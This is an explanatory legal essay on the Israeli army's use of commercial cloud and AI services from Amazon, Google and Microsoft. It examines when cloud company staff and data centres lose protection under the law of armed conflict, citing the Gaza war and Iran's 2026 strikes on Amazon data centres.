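# Commercial cloud providers serving Mamram and the law of armed conflict

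## How Mamram came to use commercial clouds

Mamram is the central computing unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and supplies data processing to the whole army. Its name is a Hebrew acronym for the Center of Computing and Information Systems. In July 2024 its commander publicly confirmed for the first time that the army was using cloud storage and artificial intelligence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the Gaza war. These companies sell commercial cloud services, in which many customers rent computing and storage in the same data centres, so an army may share a data centre with a bank or a hospital.

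The arrangement matters under the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which binds all sides in a war, whoever started it. The law protects civilians and civilian property from attack, with exceptions. Cloud companies are civilian businesses with civilian staff, but working for an army may bring their engineers or buildings within those exceptions. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 made this a practical concern. Whether the exceptions apply depends heavily on which part of the army uses which service and for what, and the public evidence on that is patchy.

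### The army's own cloud

Mordechai Kikion, a former employee of the arms maker Rafael, founded Mamram in 1959, according to the independent journalist Jack Poulson in *Microsoft and Google have been working closely with the Israeli military*. For decades the army mostly built its own systems. In *IDF colonel*, an undated JNS interview that does not mention the Gaza war, a Mamram commander identified only as Col. Y said the unit's cloud platforms allow weapons in the field, headquarters and autonomous systems to operate. She said that even a tank cannot function without data.

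Col. Racheli Dembinsky, a later commander, called the internal "operational cloud" a "weapons platform". It runs on the army's own servers and holds applications for marking bombing targets, a portal for live footage from drones over Gaza, and fire, command and control systems. One application, MapIt, lets soldiers mark targets on a shared map in real time. Another, Z-Tube, works much like YouTube and shows footage from the army's filming devices in Gaza.

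The operational cloud is technically similar to what Amazon sells. In both cases, software runs on pooled machines and users reach it over a network. But the operational cloud runs on the army's own servers, has only military users, sits on a network closed to the internet and can grow only as fast as the army can install servers. A commercial provider has more servers and rents them to anyone who pays, and a customer can add a thousand in an afternoon.

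Col. Y also said that Mamram had started to use commercial systems alongside its own, an arrangement she called a hybrid. She said the end user does not need to know which kind of cloud is in use. This makes legal analysis harder, because a company's legal position depends on which kind it is, and an enemy would know even less about that than the user does.

### The talk in Rishon LeZion

Dembinsky spoke on 10 July 2024 at the "IT for IDF" conference in Rishon LeZion, near Tel Aviv, to about 100 people from the army and industry. The online magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call obtained a recording. On 4 August, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported on the speech in *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression*. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* is an authorised repost of the investigation.

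Her account began with the ground invasion of late October 2023. An enormous number of soldiers joined the operational cloud, and the overloaded systems developed faults that threatened to slow the army down. Mamram first switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre. When that was not enough, the army decided it had to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy storage and processing on demand without housing the machines itself.

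Besides capacity, the cloud companies offered AI, which Dembinsky called their "most important" advantage. Dembinsky described a "crazy wealth of services, big data and AI" that the army's systems had come to need, and said that working with the companies had given the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

This is a striking admission from the officer in charge, but she did not specify which services the army had bought or how they had helped. The logos of Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each appeared twice on her slides. The IDF told +972 and Local Call that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from the internal cloud to the public ones. Both statements can be true if Mamram used commercial services to support the war but kept the target-marking applications on its internal cloud. In that case,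 outsiders do not know what the commercial services did.

The overload probably sped up a move to commercial clouds that the army had already begun. Col. Y's "hybrid" remark is one sign of an earlier start, if the interview predates the war. A firmer sign is a post from August 2023, two months before the war, by Lotem, the technology unit to which Mamram then belonged. In the post, as quoted by Poulson, Lotem said that the IDF's digital platform "connects four public cloud providers into a common fabric". The post did not name the four, but Poulson reasonably guesses that they were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The programme of the 2023 "IT for IDF" conference, also held before the war, included an item on combining internal computing centres with outside clouds.

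Commercial AI can also run on the army's own servers, so that the data never has to leave them, and the IDF's assurance about classified data does not address this. Col. Assaf Navot, a former army technology official now at Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the cloud, told +972 and Local Call that the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the civilian companies into the army's closed systems. In 2022 Itai Binyamin, then an AI expert working with Microsoft Azure, told a group of Mamram graduates that Microsoft's AI could run on a customer's own disconnected servers. He demonstrated with a facial recognition tool that picked out the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. This proves that the product existed and that people close to Mamram heard about it, but not that Mamram installed it on the operational cloud.

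Mamram's place in the army has changed since Dembinsky's 2024 talk. Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions*, published on 2 December 2025, reported a reorganisation of the army's computing directorate. The army closed Lotem and put Mamram into a new AI division called Bina, as reported in Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*, and Dembinsky, now a brigadier general, took over the communications division. Bina's job includes cloud computing for the entire military, according to Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*. The arrangements Dembinsky described in 2024 may therefore have changed.

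### Project Nimbus

The army did much of its cloud buying through Project Nimbus, a contract that predates the war. Israel signed the joint deal with Google and Amazon in 2021 to move government ministries onto the companies' public clouds and give the ministries access to advanced services. Google opened its data centres in Israel in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Microsoft, which had been the Defense Ministry's main cloud provider for years, lost the tender, and part of the ministry's work then began to move to Google and Amazon.

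Press reports at the time said that the army and the Defense Ministry would upload only unclassified material under Nimbus. Google has likewise long said that its work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. The investigation that Responsible Statecraft reposted contradicts at least the spirit of these statements. It found that, since October 2023 at the latest, large cloud companies had served army units that handle classified information, and that most of the purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus.

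Anatoly Kushnir, a co-founder of Comm-IT, said that the most secret material and "the operational side" were not on the civilian cloud, but that some intelligence material was. The army has also planned a separate cloud, Sirius, for its most sensitive systems. Sirius would run on the big providers' infrastructure, but it would serve only security bodies and have no connection to the internet. No company had signed the contract by August 2024, though the army was already advertising for an expert to prepare the upload of "core, operational systems" to Sirius. If that upload goes ahead, the companies will be much more closely connected to the weapons platform.

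Reports give different values for the Nimbus contract. The usual figure is $1.2 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* gives that figure but also calls the contract "multibillion-dollar". The Israeli government announced the deal as about four billion shekels, so "multibillion" may originally have referred to shekels. The headline of Quds News Network's *'Orders From Amazon'*, a partisan Palestinian report, gives $7 billion. That matches what Amazon said in 2023 it planned to spend in Israel through 2037, but Amazon's plan was an investment in its own business, including its services to civilian customers, so the figure should not be used as the price of a government contract.

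### What Amazon stored for other units

The most detailed evidence about wartime use concerns Amazon's services to the Military Intelligence Directorate, not to Mamram. Three intelligence sources told +972 and Local Call that Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the directorate with a server farm for masses of surveillance material on Gaza, in a system the army had used since at least the end of 2022. The military's own servers no longer had room for the billions of audio files. One source described working with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS, and placing "orders from Amazon" for information.

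Defence sources called the material on AWS operationally "negligible" compared with what the army kept internally. But three sources who took part in attacks said that in a number of cases it provided "supplementary information" before airstrikes on suspected militants, some of which killed many civilians. Another source used it to find out who was inside a building full of refugees and sick people where a senior Hamas member was hiding, and the army called off that strike. These accounts are anonymous, but they are more believable because they come from several people and include details that play the system down.

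On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported a second case, based on leaked documents and military sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an IDF department known as Rolling Stone sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in the early months of the war. In early 2024 the department told Amazon it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, which maps the features of a face in a picture and scores their similarity to those of another face. The department is named after a widely used army database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026).

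The Guardian did not show the documents, as ynet pointed out, and did not establish whether the 3.5 million pictures were the ones soldiers had taken at checkpoints in Gaza. Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, also co-wrote the Guardian report, so the two reports are not fully independent.

Accounts also differ on how the army used Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF used it to identify both hostages and suspected militants. Joe Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, reads the Guardian as naming Rekognition only in connection with the hostages and referring to an unspecified "facial recognition technology" for the suspects. Truzman writes for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, but his point is fair, and it matters legally because finding a kidnapped civilian is a very different use from selecting a person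 to attack. He also notes that Rolling Stone was moving data to Amazon throughout 2023, starting months before the war.

Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss its operational contracts. Neither denied the upload in its reply. Amazon did deny a separate allegation that soldiers had worked from its offices in Tel Aviv. Its spokesperson said customers "regularly visit our offices for briefings and meetings" and that any suggestion of more than that was "wrong and unsubstantiated". This allegation remains in dispute and deserves more attention than it has had, because soldiers running a military project from a company's office would bring the company's staff and premises much closer to the war than remote storage does.

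Sorted by unit, the evidence looks like this:

- Mamram: its commander's statement that the army turned to commercial clouds and valued their AI, and the earlier interview about a hybrid system. The services, the dates of purchase and the tasks are unknown.
- Other IDF units: Military Intelligence and Rolling Stone on Amazon, as above. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, used Google Photos to recognise faces in Gaza, as the Lieber Institute at West Point recounts, and it also stored data with Microsoft. Central Command, which covers the West Bank, had a project that used Rekognition on open sources, according to Quds News Network, summarising documents obtained by The Intercept (2025).
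- No named unit: the sharp rise in cloud purchases after October 2023, and an intelligence system, the basis for many attacks, that crashed under 30 times its usual number of users. The army considered moving that system to a public cloud. Whether it did is unknown.

### Distinction, and why custom governs

The basic rule is the principle of distinction. Parties to a conflict must always distinguish between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. The standard text is Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the rules on targeting.

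Israel never signed that treaty, and Iran and the United States signed but did not ratify it. All three are bound instead by customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. This changes little for the principle of distinction. The International Court of Justice called it "cardinal" in 1996, and no government claims a right to attack civilians as such. The customary rule is also more useful for the Gaza war, because it binds the parties when a state fights an armed group, while the Protocol covers only conflicts between states and certain wars of national liberation.

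The details of customary rules are difficult to settle because a dispute about what a rule means is often also a dispute about whether states ever accepted it in that form, whereas parties to a treaty have agreed to its words. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, has published influential interpretations of them, but these cannot bind states, and the United States and Israel have rejected some of them.

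Distinction also has no category for companies, only for people and objects, and Amazon consists of both. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A server hall becomes a military objective because of what it contributes to military action and what an attacker would gain by destroying it, whatever its owner intended or knew. A technician therefore does not become a target by working in a building that the enemy may lawfully bomb, and an engineer who helps to direct an attack from home does not make the employer's data centre a target.

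## Whether company staff take part in hostilities

Only individuals can take a direct part in hostilities, so whether a cloud employee loses protection from attack depends on what that person does and when. A contract with the IDF does not by itself change the legal position of any Amazon employee, whether engineer, recruiter or accountant.

No treaty defines direct participation. The most widely used definition comes from the Interpretive Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 after six years of consultations with experts. *Will the centre hold?* (Mačák, 2023) reports that France and Germany have endorsed the guidance's test for cyber operations and that the International Criminal Court has called it "useful guidance". Mačák is a legal adviser at the ICRC but wrote the paper in his own name. The United States and Israel have their own approaches, which are broader in places.

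### The ICRC's test

The ICRC sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. Military harm can be small and need not involve violence. Wiretapping the enemy's high command or clearing its mines can be enough. In the ICRC's view, manipulating a computer network or even interrupting a water supply does not meet the threshold if it has no military effect.

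The requirement of direct causation does the most to protect civilians. The act must bring about the harm "in one causal step", which excludes work that merely builds up or maintains an army's capacity. The ICRC's examples of indirect help include supplying electricity, fuel and financial services, and designing and making weapons. Such help is indirect even if the army could not fight without it. Planting a bomb causes the harm directly, but assembling it in a workshop does not. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without that lookout.

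The ICRC also counts an act as direct participation if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that causes the harm, because requiring a single causal step would exclude most of the people behind a drone strike. The wider test covers the remote pilot, the people who illuminate the target, the crews who collect data, the radio operators and the commander. It also covers analysing tactical intelligence and passing it to the attacking forces. Most of the disagreement about cloud staff is over how far this test extends.

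The last condition, belligerent nexus, is that the act must support one side by harming the other. Private motives are irrelevant, so an engineer who works only for the salary can meet this condition. It excludes a criminal who steals from a bank's computers during a war, and civilians who are "totally unaware" of the role they are playing. The exception for unaware civilians may cover many cloud employees.

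A civilian loses protection only for as long as the act lasts, including any preparation for it and travel to and from it that form part of it. Cyber operations complicate this because they can keep running after the person who launched them has gone home. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, states that many experts think protection returns once the person no longer controls the operation or its effects. On that view, an engineer who starts an automated system and then gives up control of it regains protection even while the system keeps running.

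### The case for a narrow reading

Mačák argues that most of what technology companies do for armies does not meet this test. He classes developing general cyber capabilities for military use, training military cyber staff and strengthening defences in advance as capacity building. Restoring a system after an attack has ended does not meet the test either. Employees may meet it if they "hack back", which means breaking into the system from which an enemy operation is coming.

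The main reason for reading the test this way is that nearly everyone in a country at war helps the war effort somehow. If making harm easier to inflict counted as taking part in hostilities, the enemy could lawfully shoot power-station workers and bank clerks. Cloud storage is like electricity in that an army and a hospital buy the same service from the same supplier, whose staff often do not know what a customer does with it. Amazon's statement that it has no "visibility" into what its customers run helps its staff's legal position, because people who do not know they are helping an attack can hardly be acting to support one side.

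An attacker may also struggle to tell whether an engineer is taking part in hostilities, because from outside, repairing a bank's database looks much like tuning a targeting system. The ICRC holds that armies must presume in case of doubt that a civilian is not taking part, and Greipl and colleagues apply this presumption expressly to company employees. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on whether the presumption exists.

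Even under the ICRC's version, some company staff could count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues compare selling cyber tools to selling munitions and conclude that neither is direct participation. They take the same view of employees who find unknown software flaws and share them with a party to the war. But they write that defending military networks against cyber operations could amount to direct participation, and that sharing intelligence about threats might too, if the purpose is to defend a military objective.

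Company staff who defend their networks can only sometimes rely on self-defence to show that they are not taking part in hostilities. Mačák argues that a company protecting its own networks against unlawful harm is not acting for either side, much as a civilian who fights off a looting soldier is not. The argument depends on the attack being unlawful. If a server holding army data is a lawful target, a cyber operation against it may also be lawful, and an engineer who stops it cannot rely on the comparison with looting. At a shared data centre, the engineer may be unable to tell whether an attack is lawful.

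The ICRC's working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (July 2026) maintains that technology staff are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It also warns of a "real risk" that armies will regard the employees of their enemies' suppliers as military objectives. This warning concerns how armies may act on their own reading of the law.

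### The case for a broader reading

In December 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court gave an influential broader reading of what it means to take a direct part in hostilities. The Public Committee against Torture in Israel had challenged the policy of killing suspected Palestinian militants, and the court neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole. The policy's limits depended on who takes a direct part, and the court held that a person's function is decisive. Its examples included people who operate the weapons that militants use, supervise their operation or provide service to them, "be the distance from the battlefield as it may". It excluded people who sell food or medicine, give money or general logistical support, or provide general strategic analysis.

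The judgment's passage about servicing weapons from a distance could describe a remote technician. Col. Dembinsky called Mamram's internal operational cloud a "weapons platform", and an Iranian lawyer could cite his remark and the judgment to argue that anyone who services the cloud takes a direct part in hostilities. But the argument would apply to Amazon's or Microsoft's staff only if they worked on that internal cloud. Renting storage to Military Intelligence looks more like general logistical support, which the court treated as indirect participation.

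Israel's highest court was also writing about people who help militants who have no legal right to fight, not about contractors to a regular army. But it would be odd to limit its reasoning to militants' helpers, since the rule on civilians is the same for every side. Israel would find it hard to object if Iran applied the court's standard to Israeli contractors.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* does not use the ICRC's three conditions. Its definition extends to some acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Relevant factors include the military importance of the act, its closeness to the fighting and whether soldiers traditionally do the work. The word "sustain" could cover much cloud computing, given Dembinsky's account of overloaded systems threatening to slow the army in late 2023. Yet the Manual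 also treats workers in munitions factories far from the fighting as protected civilians, and people who rent out storage seem to have at least as strong a claim to protection.

The best argument for a broader reading is equal treatment. Suppose a soldier and a contractor do the same work on the same targeting system. The enemy may attack the soldier at any time, but on a narrow reading it might never be allowed to attack the contractor. An army could then protect its most valuable work from attack by hiring civilians to do it. Some of the experts the ICRC consulted had similar doubts about protecting scientists whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

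The legal scholar Michael Schmitt objects to the wording, calling the phrase about one causal step "unfortunate". David Wallace, Shane Reeves and Trent Powell prefer the American case-by-case approach because it is more flexible. Mačák records both objections. But that flexibility mostly helps the attacker, because a list of factors that an enemy will weigh later does little to help an engineer judge beforehand whether a job is dangerous.

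The two readings also differ on how long a civilian loses protection. The Israeli court held that a civilian who takes part once or sporadically and then detaches regains protection, but that a member of an armed organisation who commits a chain of hostile acts does not regain it during the short rests between them. The ICRC rejects continuous loss of protection for civilians who keep taking part, because an attacker cannot reliably know that someone has acted before and means to do so again. If an engineer supported strikes every weekday, the ICRC's reading would allow the enemy to attack the engineer during the shift but not at home in the evening. The court's reasoning might allow both attacks, although a cloud company is not an armed organisation and the court also ruled out killing where arrest is feasible.

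### From selling storage to live support

The table applies both readings to five tasks, starting with the one furthest from the fighting. No court has ruled on whether a cloud employee took part in hostilities, so the conclusions come from applying the tests above.

| Task | Narrow reading | Broader reading | Public evidence about the IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling storage | Not direct participation | Very probably not | Reported for Mamram, Military Intelligence, Rolling Stone and Unit 8200 |
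| Routine maintenance | Not direct participation | Not for shared servers, arguably yes for a weapon system | Implied by any cloud sale. Work by company staff on Mamram's internal cloud is hypothetical |
| Defending a military network | Possible when staff stop an enemy operation | Probable, perhaps including work done in advance | Hypothetical |
| Adapting a model to find targets | Only as part of a specific operation | Probable if the model matters to combat | Hypothetical for company staff. Rolling Stone's reported use of Rekognition involved a standard product |
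| Live support to an operation | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical. No public account links a named task by company staff to a particular attack |

Whether maintenance counts as direct participation in hostilities depends on what the technician is maintaining. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that maintaining computer equipment in general does not count, even if someone later uses the equipment in the fighting. A minority made an exception for maintaining the passive cyber defences of military systems, arguing that strengthening one side weakens the other. Mačák replies that munitions workers also strengthen their side, yet states generally accept that they are not participating directly. This seems right, so the minority needs a better reason for treating the maintenance of cyber defences differently from the production of munitions.

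An engineer who installs a firewall in peacetime is building capacity, but if the same engineer later finds Iranian hackers inside an army system and shuts them out, that may defeat a military operation in one step. Here the ICRC's own statements come close to the broader reading. The position of staff who protect a whole commercial cloud is less clear, because they may be defending an army's files and a hospital's at once without knowing which the attacker wants.

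The two readings differ most over adapting a model. Amazon sells Rekognition to all sorts of customers, and Rolling Stone's use of it does not make its developers direct participants in hostilities under either reading. If an Amazon engineer trained a version to recognise suspected militants, the ICRC's exclusion of weapons design would probably still cover that work. The exclusion would not cover adjusting the model to find a particular man for a strike that night, because that work would be part of identifying a target in a specific operation. Under the broader reading, the work could count as direct participation even without a strike that night. A model that supplied names every day for months would fall between these cases, and it is unclear under both the ICRC's test and the American one whether the people who kept improving it would be taking a direct part.

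An engineer who knowingly keeps a drone feed running during an attack takes a direct part in hostilities under any reading of the law, but evidence of such live support is the hardest to find. The Military Intelligence source who described placing "orders from Amazon" was talking about requests for information made by someone working for the army, which a server could fulfil without any Amazon employee doing anything. So even if material stored with Amazon contributed to airstrikes, it does not follow that anyone at Amazon took part in them.

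The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Microsoft had sold the Israeli military thousands of hours of technical support during the Gaza war. Providing support brings staff closer to taking part in hostilities than storing data does, but "technical support" could mean anything from resetting passwords to fixing a targeting system during an operation. The legal answer would depend on the individual support requests, which are not public.

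### What follows for employees

Most cloud workers are in more danger from an attack on their data centre than from being targeted individually. France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that targeting individuals for their part in cyber operations "remains marginal", partly because they are hard to identify. A data centre is easier to find. If it is a lawful target, an attack may lawfully kill civilian technicians inside, just as an attack on a munitions factory may kill its workers. The technicians remain civilians, so the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare them and must count their expected deaths when judging whether the harm would be excessive.

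Reservists are in a different position because members of a state's armed forces may be attacked whatever work they are doing, and domestic law determines who is a member, as Greipl and colleagues explain. An Amazon engineer whom the IDF calls up to Mamram is therefore a lawful target while in service, even when writing payroll software. After release, the engineer is a civilian again and the test of direct participation applies. If the disputed claim that soldiers worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices were true, those soldiers would have been lawful targets there, and the civilians around them would have been in danger too but would have kept their legal protection.

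The Third Geneva Convention has a separate category for civilians authorised to accompany the armed forces, such as supply contractors. They stay civilians but become prisoners of war if captured. A cloud engineer posted to an army base might qualify, but one who supports the army from a company office probably would not, since the category is for people who go with the forces.

According to the ICRC, contractors also cease to be civilians when a state incorporates them into its forces, either formally or by giving them a continuous combat function. Most of the experts it consulted thought it was enough for a state to authorise them to take a direct part in hostilities, even without formal incorporation. A contract for live targeting support could therefore expose staff to attack at any time, even if they and their employer still thought of them as civilians.

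There is a case for openly enlisting company staff who take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers captured in a war between states become prisoners of war, and the enemy may not prosecute them merely for fighting. Civilians who take a direct part do not violate the law of armed conflict by doing so, but they lack this immunity, so a state that captures them can try them under its own criminal law. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, summarising the joint report on the ICRC's blog in November 2025, advise states to keep civilians away from such work where feasible, and otherwise to bring them into the armed forces or at least tell them about the risks.

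Complicity in war crimes has a separate test. Broadly, it requires a crime and help that had a substantial effect on it. The helper must generally have known of the crime or, under the International Criminal Court's statute, have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Someone who sells storage could therefore in principle be complicit without becoming a lawful target, and an engineer who supports a lawful attack may become a target without committing a war crime.

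## When a commercial data centre becomes a lawful target

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone strike nearby. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt could not tell whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site and narrowly missed or aimed at something else (*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Just Security). According to The Intercept (2026), no army had deliberately attacked private data centres before. On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran (Moffett and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*).

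People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps, and the disruption continued on 11 March. In September, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from back-ups. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and was more than Amazon's duplicate systems could withstand. Bahrain therefore probably suffered more than the one near miss of early March.

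Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Gulf data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Guards also said they had struck Amazon for supporting the US military. There is no public evidence that any army was using the sites. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if an army was using the Gulf sites, it was more likely to be running AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than storing files.

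On 11 March Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Guards, published a list headed "Iran's New Targets" (Adnkronos, *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs*, 2026). It covered about 30 sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir. The Tel Aviv sites included Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir offices and an Nvidia engineering centre, according to Euronews (2026). The digital rights group SMEX reports that Tasnim complained that American companies had supplied technology to the Israeli military.

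An attacker has to assess each building separately, rather than work from a list of companies. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies this rule to Ukrainian strikes on a Russian online retailer. An Amazon office in Tel Aviv where engineers write shopping software does not become a target just because another Amazon building stores army files. It could become one if soldiers ran operations from it.

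### The two-part test

A building is a military objective only if it meets both parts of the definition in Additional Protocol I, which states outside the treaty also accept as custom. The building must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Anything that fails either part is a civilian object.

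A commercial data centre that qualifies as a lawful target will nearly always do so by use or purpose. Schmitt explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026) that civilian infrastructure has no inherent military character, so it cannot qualify by nature. Location might matter if the data centre stood inside a military base. Use means what the building does now, while purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it, and an attacker needs reliable evidence of that intention. A looser rule would make every data centre a target, because any server could later hold army files.

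The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. Klonowska and Schmitt think that storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI all meet it. The contribution can be indirect, but it must be real, so storing personnel files on park rangers would not be enough. The United States also includes objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, with oil exports as the usual example. On that reading, Iran might argue that a data centre qualifies because it earns money for a hostile state. Most states reject the American position, and so does Schmitt, because almost any business helps to pay for a war.

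The second, stricter part of the test requires the advantage from an attack to be concrete and military, so hurting Amazon's share price or pushing a government towards negotiations does not count. A data centre that trained a targeting model last year but now serves only shops is a civilian object again, because destroying it would not weaken the army.

A data centre meets this test only if the building itself serves the military, so its operator's contract with an army is not enough. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract, but that does not show that a particular building in the Emirates serves the military. Likewise, Project Nimbus does not make every Google and Amazon site in Israel a target.

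Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a data centre is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Under the US Defense Department's manual, commanders are to presume that it is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Klonowska and Schmitt treat doubt as a matter of degree and weigh it against the target's value and the civilian harm a mistake would cause. A mistaken attack on a data centre could affect thousands of customers, and an attacker can rarely see what is on the servers.

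### Applying the test to IDF data

The best public example of a site holding IDF data is the Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv that, according to the Guardian, received Rolling Stone's photographs of Palestinians. Assuming the report is right and the photographs are still there, the building contributes to military action if the army uses them to identify suspected militants. It probably does not if nobody has opened the files since 2024.

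Iran would find the military advantage harder to show, because photographs of people in Gaza help Israel fight Hamas, and losing them would not obviously hinder Israeli operations against Iran. Iran could argue that any damage to Israeli intelligence weakens an army it is at war with, but without more detail this is close to the speculative gain that the definition of a military objective excludes. The advantage would be much easier to show for a data centre that ran AI for Israeli air strikes on Iran, but no public evidence identifies one.

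If Military Intelligence's material on Amazon's servers helped with some airstrikes, as several sources said, it would probably count as an effective contribution to military action. But destroying it might bring little military advantage, since defence sources considered the material negligible.

Outsiders cannot apply the test to the data centres serving Mamram, because its commander named three companies in 2024 but no buildings. Iranian intelligence may know more than the public does. An attack's legality depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time of the decision, so an attack could be lawful even if the public sees no basis for it. If the attacker was only guessing, the attack could be unlawful even if it destroyed an army server.

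### Civilian servers in the same building

Most commercial data centres that an army uses are dual-use objects, which serve military and civilian users at the same time. Once such a building passes the two-part test, it is a military objective, however many civilians depend on it. Proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The dispute is about whether damage to the building's civilian parts counts as civilian harm.

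The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian parts of a data centre that is a lawful target does not count as civilian harm, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. A drone strike on a server hall meets that condition because fire can spread from rack to rack. Separate buildings on one campus remain separate objects. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and try to avoid it. Schmitt takes the minority position that the civilian parts keep their protection if the attacker can identify and strike the military part alone.

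The American and Israeli view is easier to apply, since an attacker seldom knows which customer rents which rack. But it oddly leaves damage to a hospital's server out of the proportionality calculation if the server is in the same building as an army server, even though the same damage would count if the server were in the building next door.

In a hypothetical example, a data hall contains 1,000 servers. The army rents 20 of them and keeps full copies of its data at two other sites. Civilian customers, including a hospital, rent the other 980. Six technicians work there, and the enemy's drone would destroy the whole hall.

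| What the attacker considers | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | The whole hall | The whole hall |
| Civilian servers counted as harm | 0 | 980 |
| Deaths and injuries among the six technicians | Counted | Counted |
| Foreseeable injury to patients if the hospital's systems fail | Counted | Counted |
| Duty to look for a feasible way to spare the 980 servers | No | Yes |

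The copies reduce what the attacker gains. After the strike, the army still has two complete sets of its data. It has lost 20 servers and perhaps a few minutes while its systems switch to another site. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that this is a definite advantage, so the hall remains a military objective, but that the advantage is small when weighed against civilian harm. *Clouds of war*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that advantage must be assessed without regard to back-ups. If that applies only to whether the hall is a military objective, the two analyses largely agree. If it also applies to proportionality, Klonowska and Schmitt have the better argument, because an attacker who knows about the copies cannot honestly expect to gain much.

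On the ICRC's view, destroying 980 civilian servers to cause a few minutes' delay looks excessive. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker weighs the same delay against harm to the technicians and patients and any damage nearby. On that view, if the drone arrives at night when the hall is empty, and no harm to patients is foreseeable, there may be no harm to weigh against the delay, and the strike would be lawful.

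Different facts can change the answer under the ICRC's view too. If the 20 servers run AI on scarce chips and the army has no spare capacity elsewhere, the copies preserve its data but do not restore the service, so destroying the servers offers a larger military advantage. If the enemy plans to hit all three sites in one operation, it can expect to destroy the data, but it must count the civilian harm at all three. The expected civilian harm is lower if civilian customers have their own back-ups.

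Harm outside the building is harder to assess. Klonowska and Schmitt say that difficulty reaching a bank account is only an inconvenience unless it leads to a physical effect, such as severe hunger, but that losing critical medical services counts if it affects people's health. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function can count by itself. Attackers need to consider only foreseeable effects, and a data centre's customer list is seldom public, so their proportionality assessment may leave out much of the harm.

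### Whether the Gulf strikes were lawful

Klonowska and Schmitt decline to say whether Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centres were lawful. If no army was using the sites or almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects. If an army was using them, the strikes' legality depends on what Iran knew and what harm it should have expected, and the public knows too little about either.

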